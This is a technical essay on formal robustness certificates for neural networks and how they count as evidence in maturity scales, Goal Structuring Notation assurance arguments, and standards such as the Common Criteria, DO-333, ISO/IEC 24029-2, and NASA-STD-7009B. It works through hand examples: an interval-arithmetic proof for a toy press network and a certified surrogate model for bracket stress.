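# Formal robustness certificates as evidence in maturity scores and assurance arguments

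## Certificates, maturity scores and assurance arguments

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. The term also covers weaker, statistical guarantees that hold at a stated confidence, such as those from randomized smoothing. Engineers want certificates because a tiny change in input can abruptly change a trained network's output. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is turned green. They concede that the case is arguably artificial, but the literature contains many similar inputs, which researchers call adversarial examples. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because even a small region contains more inputs than anyone could try, while a proof covers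 all of them.

A formal robustness certificate might count as evidence in two engineering practices. Assessors use a maturity scale, a table of ordered levels, to grade the evidence behind a model. Safety engineers write an assurance argument, a structured chain of claims, reasons and evidence, to support a top-level claim, such as that a system is acceptably safe. Neither practice began with neural networks, and a certificate fits into each differently.

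### Local robustness

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A classifier returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is 784 numbers, each the brightness of one pixel, and the output is ten scores. Between input and output, the network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. The most popular is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

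Now fix one input x and a number ε, the radius. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if:

> for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x′ the same class as x.

The double bars stand for a distance, and the choice of distance is part of the claim. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual ones. The L0 norm counts the input numbers that changed, the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. The L∞ norm, which verification papers use widely, is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm, every pixel may independently move up or down by as much as 0.1.

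Such a region contains slightly brighter and slightly darker copies of the image, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) presents a property of exactly this form as robustness to changes in brightness. But the region also contains a vast number of speckled copies, in which neighbouring pixels have changed in opposite directions. It does not contain the same digit rotated by a few degrees, because rotation changes some pixels at the edge of a stroke from nearly black to nearly white.

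A certificate's value as evidence also depends on its radius. Meng and colleagues point out that a result at a negligible radius may not reflect the network's real robustness, while at a very large radius the altered input differs so much from the original that a change of class is reasonable. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, and a very large one could be evidence against the network.

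Researchers also disagree about what the predicted class should be compared with. The definition above, which Albarghouthi and Meng and colleagues share, requires the network to give every x′ in the region the same class it gives the original input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang require every x′ to receive the correct class. A network that classifies a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed limit sign is locally robust under the first definition but not the second. The first definition is weaker, so a claim about correctness also requires comparing the prediction with the true label.

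Local robustness is one kind of property that pairs a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output. Such a property holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot controller whose output must not be "right" in any state with an obstacle to the robot's right. That property specifies how the robot should behave, whereas local robustness only requires a network to give the same output for nearby inputs, so people can apply it to almost any network without knowing much about its task.

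### Proven, violated, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property of a network holds for every input in a given region. It returns one of three verdicts. "Proven" means the property holds for every input in the region. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. "Unknown" means the verifier reached neither result, because its method was too coarse or it ran out of time.

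The scoring rules of the annual competition for these programs include a direct check on counterexamples but not on proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for an unknown result, a crash or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if a rival produces a valid counterexample.

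Whether a verifier returns "unknown" depends on the time limit as well as on the network. The competition caps the total time for a set of related questions at six hours, enough for, say, a hundred questions at 3.6 minutes each. Some questions left unanswered after 3.6 minutes could presumably be answered in an afternoon.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. Achieving completeness as well is hard because, as Meng and colleagues note, the general problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on the worst cases as networks grow. Developers want a verifier that is sound, complete and fast, but in practice they usually give up one of these. Many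 early tools were slow. More recent ones are commonly sound and fast but sometimes return "unknown".

Meng and colleagues also describe the pair in terms of errors: a sound verifier misses no violation but may raise false alarms. These terms treat every failed proof as a rejection. That is sensible enough as an acceptance rule, but it describes the network poorly, as a small calculation shows.

### A certificate worked by hand

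Suppose an industrial press has two sensors, and a tiny network uses their readings x₁ and x₂ to detect whether a hand is in the way. The first layer comes from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's running example, but the output and the press are made up.

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

A positive margin means "hand present", and the press stays open. A hand is present at the reading (1, 0.5), so the margin should be positive. The network computes h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.5.

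Interval arithmetic is the simplest sound method for proving robustness around this reading. It replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it and passes the intervals through the network. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their difference runs from the lower end of the first minus the upper end of the second to the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval is enough. The table gives the results for two radii in the L∞ norm, alongside the true range of the margin.

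| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| x₂ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| h₁ | [1.3, 1.7] | [1.1, 1.9] |
| h₂ | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.9] |
| Margin, by intervals | [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.3, 1.3] |
| Margin, true range | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.9] |

At ε = 0.1, the interval for the margin is entirely above zero, so every reading within 0.1 of (1, 0.5) gets the class "hand present". This short calculation is a complete robustness certificate. At ε = 0.2, the lower bound is −0.3, so the method gives no certificate.

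Yet the network is robust at ε = 0.2. The bound of −0.3 comes from pairing the smallest possible h₁ with the largest possible h₂. The smallest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.8 and the largest h₂ requires x₁ = 1.2, and no single reading has both. Throughout this region both sums are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, x₁ cancels, and the margin is exactly 2x₂ − 0.5. Its minimum, at x₂ = 0.3, is 0.1. Albarghouthi calls intervals non-relational because they don't record how one value depends on another. He gives the example of a network that computes x − x. Its output is always zero, but for inputs between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic yields [−1, 1].

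For the press network, the interval method's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 4ε, so it proves robustness for any radius below 0.125. The true minimum is 0.5 − 2ε, so the network is in fact robust for any radius below 0.25. At ε = 0.3 the region includes the reading (1, 0.2), where the margin is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the press would close. Robustness is therefore proven at 0.1 and violated at 0.3. At 0.2 the network is robust but this method cannot prove it, so a failed proof does not show that a network is unsafe. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the distance from an input to the nearest change of decision the maximal safe radius. Computing it exactly is intractable for real networks, so researchers bound it from below with a proof and from above with a counterexample. Here the interval proof gives a lower bound of 0.125, and the reading (1, 0.2) gives an upper bound of 0.3.

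A more precise method tracks a linear formula in the inputs for each value, instead of only an interval. This preserves the fact that h₁ and h₂ both contain x₁, and the method would prove the case ε = 0.2 in one pass. It loses precision only at units where the input to ReLU can be negative or positive.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by cutting the region into pieces, bounding each piece separately, and cutting again wherever the bound is still too loose. In the press example, halving the range of x₁ three times gives eight strips, and plain interval arithmetic then shows that the margin is at least 0.05 in each. But the number of pieces can double with each round of cuts, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the problem. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs much of the work on graphics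 processors.

### Maturity scales

A maturity scale is a table in which each row is an element, meaning one aspect of the evidence behind a model, and each column is a level. Each cell describes the evidence that earns that level for that element. People who build computer simulations use such scales to tell others how much credibility a simulation's results deserve. The elements differ from scale to scale, so the following one is invented, with the press network in mind.

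| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | None | Readings that were at hand | Readings sampled from the intended use | The same, with an independent team repeating the test |
| Robustness | No evidence | Expert opinion | A search for counterexamples | Proof by a sound verifier |
| Use history | None | Trials in a workshop | One site in service | Several sites in service |

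To score a model, an assessor reads the evidence for each row and records the highest level whose description that evidence meets. The scores form a short profile. The press network, for example, might get 1 for test data, 3 for robustness and 0 for use history. A manager can take in the profile at a glance, compare two projects, and see from a zero that nobody has done the work. The levels are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal, so an average of the profile has no clear meaning.

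The calculation at ε = 0.1 earns Level 3 for robustness on this scale. A calculation at ε = 0.0001 would also earn it, and so would one centred on a reading that the sensors never produce, because the cell describes only a kind of evidence and all three are of that kind. The scale's designer could improve the wording by requiring, for instance, a radius larger than the known noise of the sensors. Doing so would require the designer to decide why a certificate matters for the press, so the table would then contain part of an argument as well as descriptions of evidence.

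### Assurance arguments and their notation

An assurance argument starts with the claim that somebody wants to make. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), contains the notation's current rules.

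A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim. A solution, a circle, refers to an item of evidence. A strategy, a parallelogram, describes how a group of lower claims supports the one above. A context node gives the scope in which a claim holds, and two kinds of oval hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of". An argument for the press could have four nodes:

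- Goal G1: The press is acceptably safe to operate.
- Context C1, attached to G1: One named workshop, with trained operators.
- Goal G2, supporting G1: The network gives the class "hand present" to every reading within 0.1 of (1, 0.5).
- Solution Sn1, supporting G2: The interval calculation at ε = 0.1.

The drawing follows the notation correctly, and its lower half is sound. The Working Group recommends that the goal directly above an item of evidence plainly state what that evidence shows, and G2 states no more than the calculation establishes. The problem is the step from G2 to G1, which doesn't explain how stability around one sensor reading makes a press safe.

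The Working Group illustrates this fault with a press. An author argues directly from the claim that a safety cage surrounds the drive belts to the claim that the press is acceptably safe. The Working Group calls this a leap of faith and adds intermediate steps: a strategy of addressing all identified operating hazards, and under it a goal about the hazard of hands trapped in the drive machinery, which the claim about the cage then supports. The network's certificate needs similar steps. A strategy node would go under G1, with a goal for each hazard beneath it and G2 further down, probably alongside several other goals. The strategy could not rest directly on the calculation, because the notation allows only goals to cite evidence. The claims should also still follow logically if every strategy is deleted.

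The Working Group stresses that drawing an argument does not make it true. Most assurance arguments are inductive, so good premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it. The 2021 edition lets reviewers attach a challenge, with counter-evidence, to any node or arrow, and mark the target as defeated if the challenge succeeds. If the radius in G2 were 0.3, a reviewer could defeat that goal with the single reading (1, 0.2). As the argument stands, the calculation is correct, so a reviewer should challenge the inference from G2 to G1 instead. The Working Group warns against attacking valid evidence when the fault is in how it is used.

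### From a certificate to a claim about the system

An assurance argument must explain why its evidence supports the claim above it, whereas a maturity level records that a kind of evidence exists. The cases that follow all concern what a certificate is worth under each practice, and whether credit earned in a score can carry over into an argument. The Working Group uses the phrase "evidence without argument" for projects that hand over a collection of safety reports without explaining what they are meant to demonstrate. A high maturity score can have the same flaw. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) argues that verification may support low-level claims, such as the local robustness of a network on a given input, but is insufficient by itself to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system.

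To connect a certificate to its top claim, an assurance argument must establish six things: that the certificate covers the right property, that it covers the right region, that the labels are correct, that the proof is correct, that the proof applies to the deployed code, and how the result affects the system. If the argument fails to establish any one of these, the certificate does not support the top claim.

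The property has to bear on a hazard. Local robustness helps with the press if hands get hurt because small sensor disturbances flip the decision. If the danger is a thick glove that produces a reading unlike anything in the training data, a proof about small disturbances doesn't address it. Albarghouthi observes that people want much more from an image classifier than stability under small pixel changes, such as stability under rotation and changes in contrast, and that nobody can write all of it down. He is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification.

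The property is also proved only for a particular region of inputs. If each sensor can give any value from 0 to 2, the square around (1, 0.5) at ε = 0.1 covers one hundredth of the possible readings. A hundred such squares would tile the whole range, but no useful network could be robust in all of them, because the right answer changes somewhere from "hand present" to "clear" and some squares must straddle that line. For MNIST images the tiling would take 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, most of which contain only meaningless noise, so the share of the space that a proof covers is not a good measure. The certified regions need to be judged against the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is specified to operate) and the operational profile (the probability distribution of the inputs it meets there). The Working Group's tests for a weak argument include coverage, because evidence about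 a subset of the known hazards does not establish a conclusion about all of them.

Local robustness compares the network's outputs only with each other, so showing that they are correct also requires labels. Somebody must establish that the predicted class at the centre of the region is correct and that the true class is the same throughout the region. The verifier checks neither. Both can be hard to settle even for people. Zhao and colleagues mention images that different people label differently, so no classifier could agree with everyone.

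A verifier can produce an incorrect proof even when its method is sound, because verifiers are large programs and programs have bugs. Their methods also usually assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round, so a bound that is barely positive deserves some suspicion. The competition's 150-point penalty for a wrong answer suggests that its organisers consider wrong answers a real possibility.

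Even a flawless proof applies only to the network that the verifier received, typically a file of weights. The press controller may run a compiled version that uses lower-precision arithmetic and receives sensor readings rescaled by other code. After a year, it may run a retrained network under the same name. The Working Group classifies the general problem as one of relevance and gives the example of using test results from an earlier version of a program to support a claim about a later one.

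The last link runs from the network's output to what happens in the world. A single wrong classification may be harmless if the controller waits for several agreeing readings before it closes the press, or if a light curtain stops the machine independently. Zhao and colleagues note that most safety-critical systems have such backup channels, so engineers should derive the network's required reliability from the design of the whole system. They also caution that a situation that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other, so the two may fail together. A correct classification can also come too late. If the brake needs half a second and the hand arrives in a quarter of a second, the operator is injured even though the class "hand present" is correct and the certificate is valid.

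## How software certification gives credit for formal proofs

Two certification schemes for conventional software have rules for crediting formal proofs. The Common Criteria, which governments use for security products, require formal methods at the highest assurance levels. DO-333, a supplement to the standard for aircraft software, lets developers use a proof instead of tests to show that software meets a written requirement. Either scheme could serve as a model for crediting robustness certificates. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers neural networks directly, but it describes how to carry out a proof without specifying how much credit the proof should receive.

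### The Common Criteria: credit for rigour

Under the Common Criteria, a developer writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security functions, and an evaluator checks the product against it. A product that passes can receive an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines these levels in a table laid out like a maturity scale. But a product gets one overall level instead of a separate score for each area. It must meet every requirement in that level's column without exception, so an excellent proof cannot make up for missing delivery procedures.

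Formal work appears only near the top:

| Level | Specification and design | Attackers the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL4 | Complete specification, modular design | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| EAL5 | The same in semi-formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Also a formal specification and a formal high-level design | High |

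A semi-formal notation has fixed rules, while a formal one also has an exact mathematical meaning, so people can prove things about what they write in it. At EAL6, the developer formally models some security policies, such as a rule that no user can read another user's files. At EAL7, the developer also writes formal versions of the specification and the high-level design and shows that the two correspond.

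Formal proofs do not reduce the testing required at EAL7. The developer must test down to the level of the implementation, and an independent evaluator must confirm all the results, rather than only a sample as at lower levels.

The levels grade rigour, and the security target sets out what the developer claims. Those claims come from the definition of the security problem, the objectives and the requirements, and the table's rows for these three stay the same from EAL2 to EAL7. The claims for two EAL7 products can therefore be very different, and a narrow claim is easier to prove. According to the Common Criteria, EAL7 is currently practical only for products with tightly focused security functions.

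Like the invented scale, a level of this kind for the press network would not show whether the radius is useful. From EAL2 upwards, however, the Common Criteria require the developer to derive the security requirements from threats, policies and assumptions instead of just listing them. The invented scale had no such rule, but a robustness scale could copy it and award no credit until the developer has derived the radius from a hazard.

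The levels have been stable. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the same criteria as ISO/IEC 15408, and the second edition of Part 5 (ISO/IEC, 2026) updated the terminology, corrected mistakes and kept all seven levels. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), no new evaluations could start under the older version 3.1 after June 2024, except those claiming "exact conformance" to a published profile, which may start until the end of 2026.

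### DO-333: credit for an objective

Aviation authorities assess aircraft software against DO-178C, a standard made up of objectives. A developer turns system requirements into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements, source code and finally executable code. The objectives require evidence that each step's output complies with its input. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, counts 66 objectives for the most critical software under the previous edition, DO-178B.

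Developers have usually met the objectives for executable code by testing. DO-333, a supplement that the standards body RTCA published with the avionics software standard DO-178C in December 2011, lets them use formal analysis instead for some or many of these objectives. Airbus had already obtained credit for proofs on the A380 under the older edition, DO-178B, but Joyce, who helped to draft DO-333, reports that persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial.

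*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes unit proof, the technique Airbus uses. An engineer writes the low-level requirement for a function as a precondition and a postcondition, then writes the function in C. A theorem prover tries to show that the code meets the requirement for every permitted input. This replaces unit testing, in which engineers run the function on chosen inputs. Airbus still tests how the functions work together, because it writes the high-level requirements in ordinary language.

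NASA commissioned worked examples to help developers and authorities apply the supplement. *DO-333 Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) applies three families of formal methods to a two-channel Flight Guidance System, the part of the avionics that generates steering commands. One is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Suppose, to simplify, that a high-level requirement is for exactly one channel to be in command at any time. Testers would try many sequences of button presses and failures, while a model checker would cover every sequence the model allows and either find none that breaks the requirement or return one that does.

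If it finds none, the developer can claim credit toward one objective, that the low-level design complies with this high-level requirement. The result does not count toward the objective that the design be compatible with the target computer. Cofer and Miller also caution that their examples are not a complete certification effort.

### What DO-333 asks of a proof

The developer must justify the claim that the method is sound. Under the draft wording that Joyce quotes, the method must not report a property as true if there is any possibility that it is false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values that a sensor can send.

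The developer must also assess each software tool under the tool qualification rules. If a tool replaces or automates a check and nobody verifies its output by other means, the developer must qualify it, which means giving the authority evidence that the tool does its job reliably.

The formal statement must also be a conservative representation of the original, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a controller that switches power on and off in response to inputs x, y and z. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. The model then implies that once z has switched the power off, it stays off until x arrives. In the real system, y can switch it on again, so a valid proof leads to a false conclusion. For the same reason, a developer who proves something about source code must show that it still holds after compilation.

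Finally, the developer needs a substitute for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test runs may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. A proof runs no code, so DO-333 replaces the measurement with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot set out:

- Confirm that the proofs cover every requirement and that their assumptions are justified.
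- Confirm that the requirements specify an output for every input condition.
- Confirm that data flows only where the design intends.
- Review the code, by means other than formal analysis, for parts that no requirement explains.

The second activity has a limit, because no formal method can find every missing requirement. In *FM@Collins*, a talk on formal methods at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2019) said that these methods could eliminate some tests but not all. He answered "Maybe" to the question of whether they could satisfy certification objectives.

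### ISO/IEC 24029-2: a method without a pass mark

ISO/IEC (2023) wrote 24029-2 for developers who assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. The first edition, from August 2023, was still the published one in July 2026. It covers four properties:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
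- Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output.
- Reachability describes whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment.

Stability is the closest of these to local robustness, but its region need not be limited to inputs within a small distance of a given one. One example in the standard is the set of all rotations of a car image by up to five degrees, which a certificate in the L∞ norm would not cover.

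The assessor must define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected stability property. For the press, these would be all readings within 0.1 of (1, 0.5), the two classes, and an unchanged decision. The attributes that delimit the inputs must be clear, and the assessor needs to know beforehand roughly what the network should output. To compare two networks fairly, the assessor must use the same task, inputs and objective for both. A stability result covers a whole region of inputs, so good performance on a validation set cannot replace it.

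Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, the assessor can ask either whether the variation stays under a threshold or how large the stable region is. The clauses on stability set no number for either question, and the standard's table of contents lists no clause on levels or acceptance. The draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, requires that thresholds be defined and the choice justified in the documentation (ISO/IEC, 2025), which leaves the pass mark to whoever runs the assessment. A claim to have followed 24029-2 therefore describes a way of working, and a reader still needs the region, the property and the verdict to know anything about the network.

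### Would a network certificate qualify?

Credit for an objective is easier to use in an assurance argument than credit for rigour, because it comes with a claim. "This function meets this requirement" can be a goal in the argument, with the proof as the solution beneath it. An EAL7 rating can be used this way only after somebody adds the claims from the security target. But even an accepted DO-333 proof does not establish the top claim. Joyce points out that DO-178B is not a safety standard, because safety requirements come into the software process from outside and the objectives concern whether the software implements them correctly. Somebody else has to show that the requirements remove the hazards.

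The interval proof for the press network would pass the soundness test, at least in exact arithmetic. Moy and Ledinot report that Dassault-Aviation experimented with the same technique on flight control software. A tool that propagates intervals helped to prove about 85 percent of a few hundred assertions, and theorem provers handled the rest. The tool also accounted for rounding in computer arithmetic. A certificate from randomized smoothing holds only at a stated confidence, so it may be false. Read literally, the draft wording on soundness excludes such a certificate, however small the chance of error.

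Conservative representation is in one respect easier for a network than for ordinary software, because the network is already a mathematical function and the verifier can often work on it directly, without a simplified model. However, engineers may change the numerical precision at deployment to suit the hardware. ISO/IEC warn in the draft of Part 3 that this can affect robustness, so the developer would need an equivalent of the Airbus check on compiled code.

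Whether the assumptions are realistic depends on the input. A manufacturer's data might justify the assumption that noise changes each of the press's sensor readings by less than 0.1. For a camera, a limit on the change in each pixel describes electronic noise reasonably well, but rain on the lens can change many pixels by a large amount.

Tool qualification is possible in principle but would take work. The press calculation needs no qualified tool because anyone can check it by hand. The calculation for a network with millions of weights is too large to check that way, and the verifier that performs it may have bugs, so an authority would have good reason to insist on qualification.

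The condition on requirements is the hardest to meet. If the press has the requirement "The network shall detect a hand whenever one is present," local robustness is not a conservative representation of it, because a robust network can still be wrong. The certificate would exactly prove a requirement such as "At the reading (1, 0.5), a disturbance of up to 0.1 shall not change the class." It could then earn the credit, provided that somebody can explain why the press needs that requirement. In European aviation, such a requirement could at least be tied to the stability objective in the guidance on machine learning.

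One such requirement is far from a complete set. Under DO-333, the developer has to specify an output for every input condition, but with the sensor range assumed earlier, this requirement covers only a hundredth of the possible readings. Going back to tests would not fill the gap. Cofer (2023) observes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that full structural coverage of a neural network is too easy to reach and cannot detect unintended behaviour. For example, the press network's code has no branches, so a single test reading runs every line. A reviewer also cannot look for code that no requirement explains, because individual weights and neurons do not correspond to requirements.

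Learned perception may have no suitable requirement to verify against. Airbus can write down what a C function should compute, but nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, which is largely why developers train a network on examples. The examples then serve as much of the specification, so the developer has to argue that they are complete and representative. Cofer proposed starting with networks that take a small number of sensor values, each with a known minimum and maximum. He thought these could be approved even for the most critical functions, with formal methods as one way to justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour. In 2023, he thought complex networks could not yet meet the same objectives.

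## Scoring a learned model on simulation credibility scales

Engineers train neural networks to imitate slow computer simulations, so two American maturity scales for simulations, one from Sandia National Laboratories and one from NASA, are now also relevant to neural networks. A robustness certificate for such a network might raise some of its scores, depending on how an assessor reads the level descriptions.

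### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, designed their scale for programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat and stress vary through space and time. An assessor scores six elements:

- **Representation and geometric fidelity:** how much of the system's shape and structure the model simplifies or leaves out.
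- **Physics and material model fidelity:** how far the model rests on physics and how much calibration it needs.
- **Code verification:** whether faulty algorithms or software errors corrupt the results.
- **Solution verification:** whether numerical errors, or human errors in running the code, corrupt the results.
- **Model validation:** how carefully the modellers have compared the results with measurements.
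- **Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis:** how thoroughly the modellers have traced uncertainties through to the results and found out which inputs matter most.

Each element gets a level from 0 to 3, based on how rigorous the assessment is and how independent its reviewers are.

| Level | Assessment of accuracy and completeness | Peer review | Typical use of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
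| 0 | Little or none, mostly personal judgment | None required | Scoping studies |
| 1 | Some, informal | Some, by an internal group | Design support |
| 2 | Some, formal | Some, by an external group | Support for qualification |
| 3 | Formal | Nearly all, by an independent external group | Qualification or certification |

"Formal" here just means "not informal." The detailed descriptions of Level 3 call for benchmark tests, comparisons with measurements and independent review, but none mentions a mathematical proof about a model's output.

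Each element also has its own conditions, and each level adds to those of the level below. For solution verification, Level 1 requires a qualitative estimate of the numerical errors. Level 2 requires a quantitative estimate showing that these errors are small for some of the relevant outputs. At Level 3, the errors must be small for all the important outputs, and somebody must independently reproduce the important simulations. If only half of a level's conditions are met, the assessor can give a fractional score, such as 1.5.

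The result is a profile such as [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0]. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend against aggregating scores, for example across subsystems. They concede that management reviews often require a summary, and suggest always giving the minimum, average and maximum.

They also warn that users commonly mistake a rising score for improving accuracy. In their example, analysts who had ignored uncertainty start to vary the strength of a component's welded joints and find that it has a large effect. The last score in the profile rises from 0 to 1. The simulation's predictions are as accurate as before, but the decision maker now knows one reason to doubt them.

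A purely learned model scores badly on the second element, physics fidelity. Level 0 includes every fully empirical model, which Oberkampf and colleagues define as one based entirely on statistical fits of experimental data. A network trained only on measurements therefore scores 0 on this element, however stable its output is. It is less clear whether the definition covers a network trained on the output of a physics simulation.

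### Results robustness in NASA's standard

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) originated in a review after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It has eleven factors, each with levels from 0 to 4. Five concern the model as built, and six concern the results of a particular use. NASA gives no partial credit, so results that meet all but one of the conditions for Level 3 stay at Level 2.

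One of the six factors is called results robustness. Despite the name, it grades how thoroughly the analysts know the sensitivity of their results to the model's variables and parameters. The factor was already in a presentation by NASA (2010) and remains in the current revision.

| Level | Evidence for results robustness |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | Sensitivity estimated by analogy with similar problems |
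| 2 | Sensitivity measured for a few variables, with few or none of the most sensitive ones identified |
| 3 | Sensitivity measured for many variables, including many of the most sensitive, and for some combinations |
| 4 | Sensitivity measured for most variables, including most or all of the most sensitive, and for many combinations |

As a guideline, "few" means less than 20 percent of the variables and parameters, "many" means 20 to 50 percent, and "most" means more than half.

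The level depends on how well analysts have measured a model's sensitivity, so a model whose output varies widely can earn Level 4 if they have measured that variation, while a very stable model earns Level 0 if nobody has analysed it. This makes sense for a simulation, because NASA expects a good model to be sensitive to the same things as the real system. If the flow through a real valve changes sharply with temperature, the simulated flow should too. A robustness certificate, by contrast, always sets an upper limit on how much the output can change.

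NASA applies the same scale to learned models. The handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026) covers surrogate models, which approximate more detailed models with less computation. Engineers who use a machine-learned surrogate for a critical decision must assess its credibility as they would for any other model. A surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it approximates and adds its own. The handbook's guidance on AI models calls for evidence about the training data, the construction of the network and its performance on independent validation data, but does not mention formal proofs.

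### A surrogate with a certificate

The following surrogate is invented. An engineer simulates the peak stress in a metal bracket from four inputs: load, thickness, temperature and the stiffness of the mounting. Each run takes hours, so the engineer trains a network on a few thousand runs and keeps 500 others for testing. Around each test point xᵢ, a verifier then proves that the network's output f changes by at most 2 percent:

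> for all x′ in the box around xᵢ, |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ 0.02 · |f(xᵢ)|

The box lets every input move up or down by 1 percent of its range.

This formula includes neither the real stress nor the simulated stress. Suppose the true stresses run from 100 to 300 megapascals (MPa) and training has failed so badly that the surrogate always returns 200. Its output changes by 0 percent in every box, so it would pass with boxes of any size. Yet its answer is double the true value at the low end and a third too low at the high end.

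Comparing the surrogate with the 500 test runs would reveal this failure immediately, but the certificate cannot. The certificate would also miss subtler errors, such as predictions that are exactly 50 MPa below the simulation's everywhere.

Proven stability can even count against a surrogate. Suppose one of the boxes contains brackets close to buckling, and the real stress rises from 200 MPa at the centre to 220 MPa near a corner. If the surrogate is exactly right at the centre, the certificate limits its prediction to 204 MPa throughout the box, so near that corner it must be at least 16 MPa too low.

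### Solution verification and sensitivity analysis

A solver for the bracket's equations divides the metal into a mesh of small pieces, which introduces a numerical error. To verify the solution, engineers refine the mesh and check that the answer barely changes. The certificate looks similar, since it also shows that a small change leaves the output almost the same. It can help with numerical errors if another program computes the surrogate's inputs. If the inputs stay inside the box around a test point despite that program's errors, the surrogate's output stays within 2 percent of its value at that point.

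However, mesh refinement changes the approximation to a fixed problem, while the verifier changes only the problem. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that learned models add to the usual ones. Sampling error comes from training on limited, possibly noisy data, and optimization error comes from training that does not reach the best solution. Both are in the network's weights before the verifier starts, and the certificate measures neither. An assessor should therefore give the certificate no credit for solution verification beyond a note about errors in the inputs.

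The case for counting it as sensitivity analysis is better. The 2 percent limit holds across the whole box, which covers changes to the load alone, to the thickness alone, and to any combination of the four inputs. The usual local method computes a derivative at one point, which takes little computation but assumes that the model is roughly linear nearby. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, point out that a derivative of zero may mean either a minimum or an inflection point, which have different consequences for robustness. A proof over the whole box does not assume linearity.

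But the 2 percent is a joint limit, so it does not identify which inputs matter. Thickness may account for nearly all of the change and temperature for none, or the reverse. NASA's Levels 3 and 4 require the analysts to have found many or most of the most sensitive variables. An assessor could perhaps defend Level 2, which allows them to have found none. Even Level 2 is generous, because a limit on a sensitivity is less informative than a measured value, and because the levels concern results about the real system. For the constant surrogate, for example, the same analysis would show that load has no effect on stress.

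The engineer could learn more from the same verifier by varying one input at a time. Four inputs at 500 points make 2,000 cases, and varying the six possible pairs of inputs would add 3,000. In each case, the verifier would look for the smallest limit it can prove on the change in stress, and a search would look for the largest change that actually occurs. If the two numbers are close, the engineer knows the surrogate's sensitivity in that box almost exactly and can rank the inputs. This would be good evidence for Level 3 or 4 once somebody has checked that the surrogate's sensitivities match the bracket's. The evidence would be just as good if thickness changed the stress by 15 percent and the original certificate failed.

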